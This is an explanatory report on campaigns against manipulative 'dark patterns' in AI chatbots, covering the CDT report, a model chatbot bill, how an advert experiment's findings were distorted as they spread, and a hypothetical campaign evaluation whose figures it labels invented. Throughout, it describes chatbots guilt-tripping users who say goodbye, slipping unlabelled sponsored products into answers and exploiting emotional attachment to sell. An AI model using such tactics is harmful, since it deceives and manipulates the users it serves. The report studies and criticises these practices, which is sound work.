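The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, has done the most to apply the term "dark patterns" to chatbots. It published a commentary, *AI-Powered Deception* (2025), and then a full report, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). The researchers reviewed existing lists of dark patterns and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots. These fall into five groups: exploiting users' data, misleading them, prolonging their use, simulating a relationship and pressing them to pay.

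Some of the examples in Joshi and colleagues' report come from real products. Replika advertises that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", while smaller text gives the total number of people who have joined as 10 million. Other examples are only possibilities. The researchers had no evidence that companies show adverts to users at vulnerable moments, and hadn't seen a chatbot demand payment to keep its memories of a user. The report therefore lists what to look for but doesn't measure how common any of it is. The list includes "Cuteness of Companions", although the researchers accept that an artistic style isn't necessarily deceptive.

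The requests are mainly for developers. Chatbots should let conversations end, make simulated emotion optional, label sponsored recommendations, and not use emotional attachment to sell. An outsider can easily check whether a chatbot lets conversations end and whether it labels sponsored recommendations.

Other groups have appealed directly to lawmakers. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) announced a draft law that EPIC wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay. More than 70 organisations endorsed the approach, including ParentsSOS, a group founded by bereaved parents. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) had earlier warned the public that the advertising industry could move into chatbots next.

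| Campaign | Audience | Request | Reach | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT report | Developers | Let conversations end, label adverts, stop selling through attachment | Press coverage and a podcast | None reported |
| Model chatbot bill | Legislators | Adopt the bill's protections | Endorsed by over 70 organisations | None reported |
| *From chatbots to adbots* | The public | Consider the risks of adverts in chatbots | Not reported | None reported |

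Endorsements and press coverage show that a campaign got attention, but not whether anyone learned to recognise a manipulative tactic or whether a company stopped using one.

Groups of affected users want different things, which complicates a campaign. Some bereaved families want much stricter rules. But when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users who were attached to its warmer tone were distressed, and Joshi and colleagues quote one who called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Replika users had reacted similarly in 2023, when the company made its chatbots less romantic. A campaign against simulated affection that ignores these people could harm some of them, and they may well oppose it in public. They are more likely to support a campaign against chatbots that guilt-trip users who want to leave, since it doesn't ask companies to take the companion away.

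Campaigners also haven't settled on a name. Brignull's website now uses "deceptive patterns", and lists the Center for Democracy & Technology's report under that heading. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) write about "relationship-based deceptive patterns". Lachman (May 2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, described personalised persuasion by chatbots as "something we don't have words for yet". Terms do exist, but Ruth would use few of them. A plain description such as "It guilt-trips you when you try to leave" is longer than a technical term but needs no explanation.

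Dates can rule out some claims of success. Washington's governor signed a chatbot law that targets "manipulative engagement techniques" on 24 March 2026, according to Loring's *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026). The CDT report came out two months after the signing, so it can't have influenced the law. The coalition's model bill came out two months before the signing, but legislators had probably begun work on their own bill by then. In Virginia, the legislative commission JCOTS published *AI Chatbots* (2026), on companionship and minors, in August, but it supplements a 2025 report, so the commission's interest in chatbots also predates both campaigns.

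### How "most people didn't notice" reached the public

In the advert experiment by Tang and colleagues, a chatbot wove product placements into its answers. The main finding changed as it spread.

| Where it appeared | What readers learned |
|---|---|
| The paper | 67% to 88% of people in the advert groups noticed products or brands, and "fewer" recognised them as advertising |
| The researchers' slides | "Only 51.7%" noticed the label on the adverts |
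| The researchers' article for the public | "most participants didn't recognize that they were being manipulated" |
| One headline | "You probably wouldn't notice" |
| Another headline | "You may not notice" |
| A summary added to one reprint | "Users often trust sponsored AI responses without recognising commercial manipulation" |

The claim that "most" participants failed to recognise the manipulation comes from the researchers' own article, not from journalists. The Media Online published it as *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), and Fast Company Middle East published it under a milder headline, *You may not notice if an AI chatbot responds with ads*. The article gives the number of participants, 179, but not how many failed to recognise the manipulation. The paper doesn't include that figure either, only the statement that "few" people without the label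 noticed the adverts. About a third of the participants used a chatbot without adverts, so they had none to notice.

"Most" may still be right, but it combines three separate things: seeing a brand name, realising that it is an advert, and thinking that the advert is manipulative. The paper gives a clear figure for the first. The figure in the slides measures a fourth, whether people saw the word "Sponsored". By the time the finding reaches a headline, "participants" has also become "you".

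A campaign that needs a number should use the one from the book experiment, in which 22% of people reported bias when the chatbot openly pushed certain titles. The campaign could say, "In one experiment, only about one in five people noticed a chatbot pushing certain books," which is accurate and almost as striking as the headline.

Later accounts changed the research on goodbyes in similar ways. Joshi and colleagues write that "21 percent of the responses" implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot. The original figure was 21% of the *manipulative* responses, or roughly 8% of all replies from the five apps that used such tactics. They also describe users saying goodbye, although GPT-4o played the users. Lachman drops the word "companion", so readers could easily think that any chatbot pleads with them to stay.

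Luria, one of the report's researchers, said in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* that dark patterns "shape users' interactions with all the major AI chatbot interfaces". That could be true, but a literature review with illustrative examples can't establish it. The claim is also close to saying that every chatbot manipulates you.

A finding can matter without wide coverage. The slides by Tang and colleagues are on the FTC's website, so the experiment reached a regulator that can act on it. The CDT report was still getting attention two months after publication, when Luria and one of the researchers who studied goodbyes appeared in the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026).

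### How worried people are

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Pew has since published *Americans and AI 2026*, which deals with chatbots in particular.

General concern about AI is a poor guide to how people feel about manipulation, since someone may worry about her job but be happy with her chatbot. The advert experiment gives more direct evidence, although its participants weren't a representative sample. When researchers asked all 179 about the benefits and drawbacks of advertising through chatbots, 53 mentioned worse answers, 39 mentioned bias and 26 mentioned manipulation. These are minimum figures, because people rarely list everything they think when answering an open question. Yet 120 of the participants tended to trust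 the chatbot they had just used. Of all the participants, 35% thought they could spot a chatbot's adverts, 35% thought they couldn't and 30% said it would depend.

People seem ready to object to manipulation once someone raises the subject, but they don't seem to apply that objection to the chatbot they are using. A campaign may need to focus more on showing people what manipulation looks like and where to report it than on convincing them that it is bad.

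Opinion polls also rarely ask people what they believe others think, which is the question that matters most for a norm. Suppose 75% of users object to guilt trips, but users guess that only 45% do. A campaign can close that gap by publishing the first figure, but publishing it will change nothing if users already guess correctly.

### Evaluating a campaign

Suppose a consumer group plans a six-week campaign called "Let people leave", which calls for companion apps that don't make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The group randomly chooses 20 of 40 towns to see the adverts now. The other 20 serve as the comparison group until they see the adverts nine months later. In each town, researchers survey 100 adults before the campaign and a different 100 afterwards, so that taking the first survey can't affect anyone's answers to the second.

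The comparison towns matter because people's views may change anyway. If a lawsuit about a chatbot makes national news during the six weeks, awareness will rise everywhere. Researchers estimate the campaign's effect by subtracting the change in the comparison towns from the change in the campaign towns:

effect = (after − before, campaign towns) − (after − before, comparison towns)

All the figures below are invented.

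| Measure | Campaign towns | Comparison towns | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies flagged | 55% → 70% | 55% → 58% | +12 points |
| Ordinary replies flagged | 20% → 31% | 20% → 21% | +10 points |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.97 → 1.02 | 0.97 → 1.01 | +0.01 |
| Object to guilt trips | 74% → 76% | 74% → 75% | +1 point |
| Average guess at the share of others who object | 45% → 61% | 45% → 47% | +14 points |
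| Average guess at the share of goodbyes that meet with pressure | 35% → 52% | 35% → 36% | +16 points |
| Complaints per 100,000 adults in three months | 2 → 9 | 2 → 3 | +6 |

Recognition rose by 12 points, but false alarms rose almost as much, and people's ability to tell manipulative messages from harmless ones hardly changed. The group's next adverts should show guilt trips and friendly goodbyes side by side.

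The campaign did much better on perceived norms. Most people already objected to guilt trips and the campaign didn't change that, but they now realise that others object too. Unfortunately, they also think that chatbots respond to about half of goodbyes with pressure, when the rate in the study of six apps was 31%. The adverts have made the practice seem more common as well as more unpopular. The group should find out which advert made it seem more common, perhaps one that said "they all do it", and drop it.

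The rise in complaints probably means that more people knew what to report, not that chatbots got worse. Researchers should read the complaints as well as count them, because a regulator can investigate one that names the app and quotes the reply, but not one like "my chatbot is creepy."

The results from 4,000 people per survey are less precise than they look, because people in the same town read the same local news and talk to one another, which makes their answers similar. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ measures how similar their answers are. If ρ is 0.02, the divisor is 2.98, and the 4,000 people provide about as much information as 1,340 independent respondents. The survey after the campaign would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points between the two sets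 of towns on a yes-or-no question. It couldn't detect a one-point change in the share of people who object. Adding towns would improve precision more than surveying more people in each town.

The comparison towns can't show whether the campaign changed the apps, because a company normally updates its app for the whole country at once. To measure that, researchers can open test accounts and say goodbye to each app 200 times a month. These test conversations would give watchdogs a record to follow, which Lachman argues private conversations don't. The researchers should start several months before the campaign and include apps it doesn't name, for comparison.

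Suppose the campaign names two apps. Over the next three months, the share of their replies containing guilt trips falls from 40% to 10%, while the share in four other apps stays at about 25%. A drop soon after the adverts began, and only in the named apps, would be fairly good evidence that the campaign worked. But the companies could have decided on the change before the campaign, so the group should check the release notes and ask them.

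The evaluation should also check what replaced the guilt. If promises of "one more thing" rose from 8% to 30% of replies in the same two apps, the share of replies using either tactic fell only from 48% to 40%, assuming no reply used both. This is a danger because, in experiments, that promise kept people talking longest and annoyed them least. A campaign that made companies switch from guilt to curiosity could leave users worse off, even if guilt-tripping had nearly disappeared.

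The group should write down beforehand what would count as success. It might require a rise of at least 10 points in people's guesses about how many others object, no significant rise in false alarms, and a fall of a third in total pressure at the named apps. It should also interview some heavy users of companion apps, and stop or change the adverts if they are causing distress.

Then it should repeat the surveys and the test conversations six months after the last advert, before the adverts run in the comparison towns. If people's guesses have gone back to 45% and the guilt trips have returned, the campaign got attention for a while but didn't change the norm.
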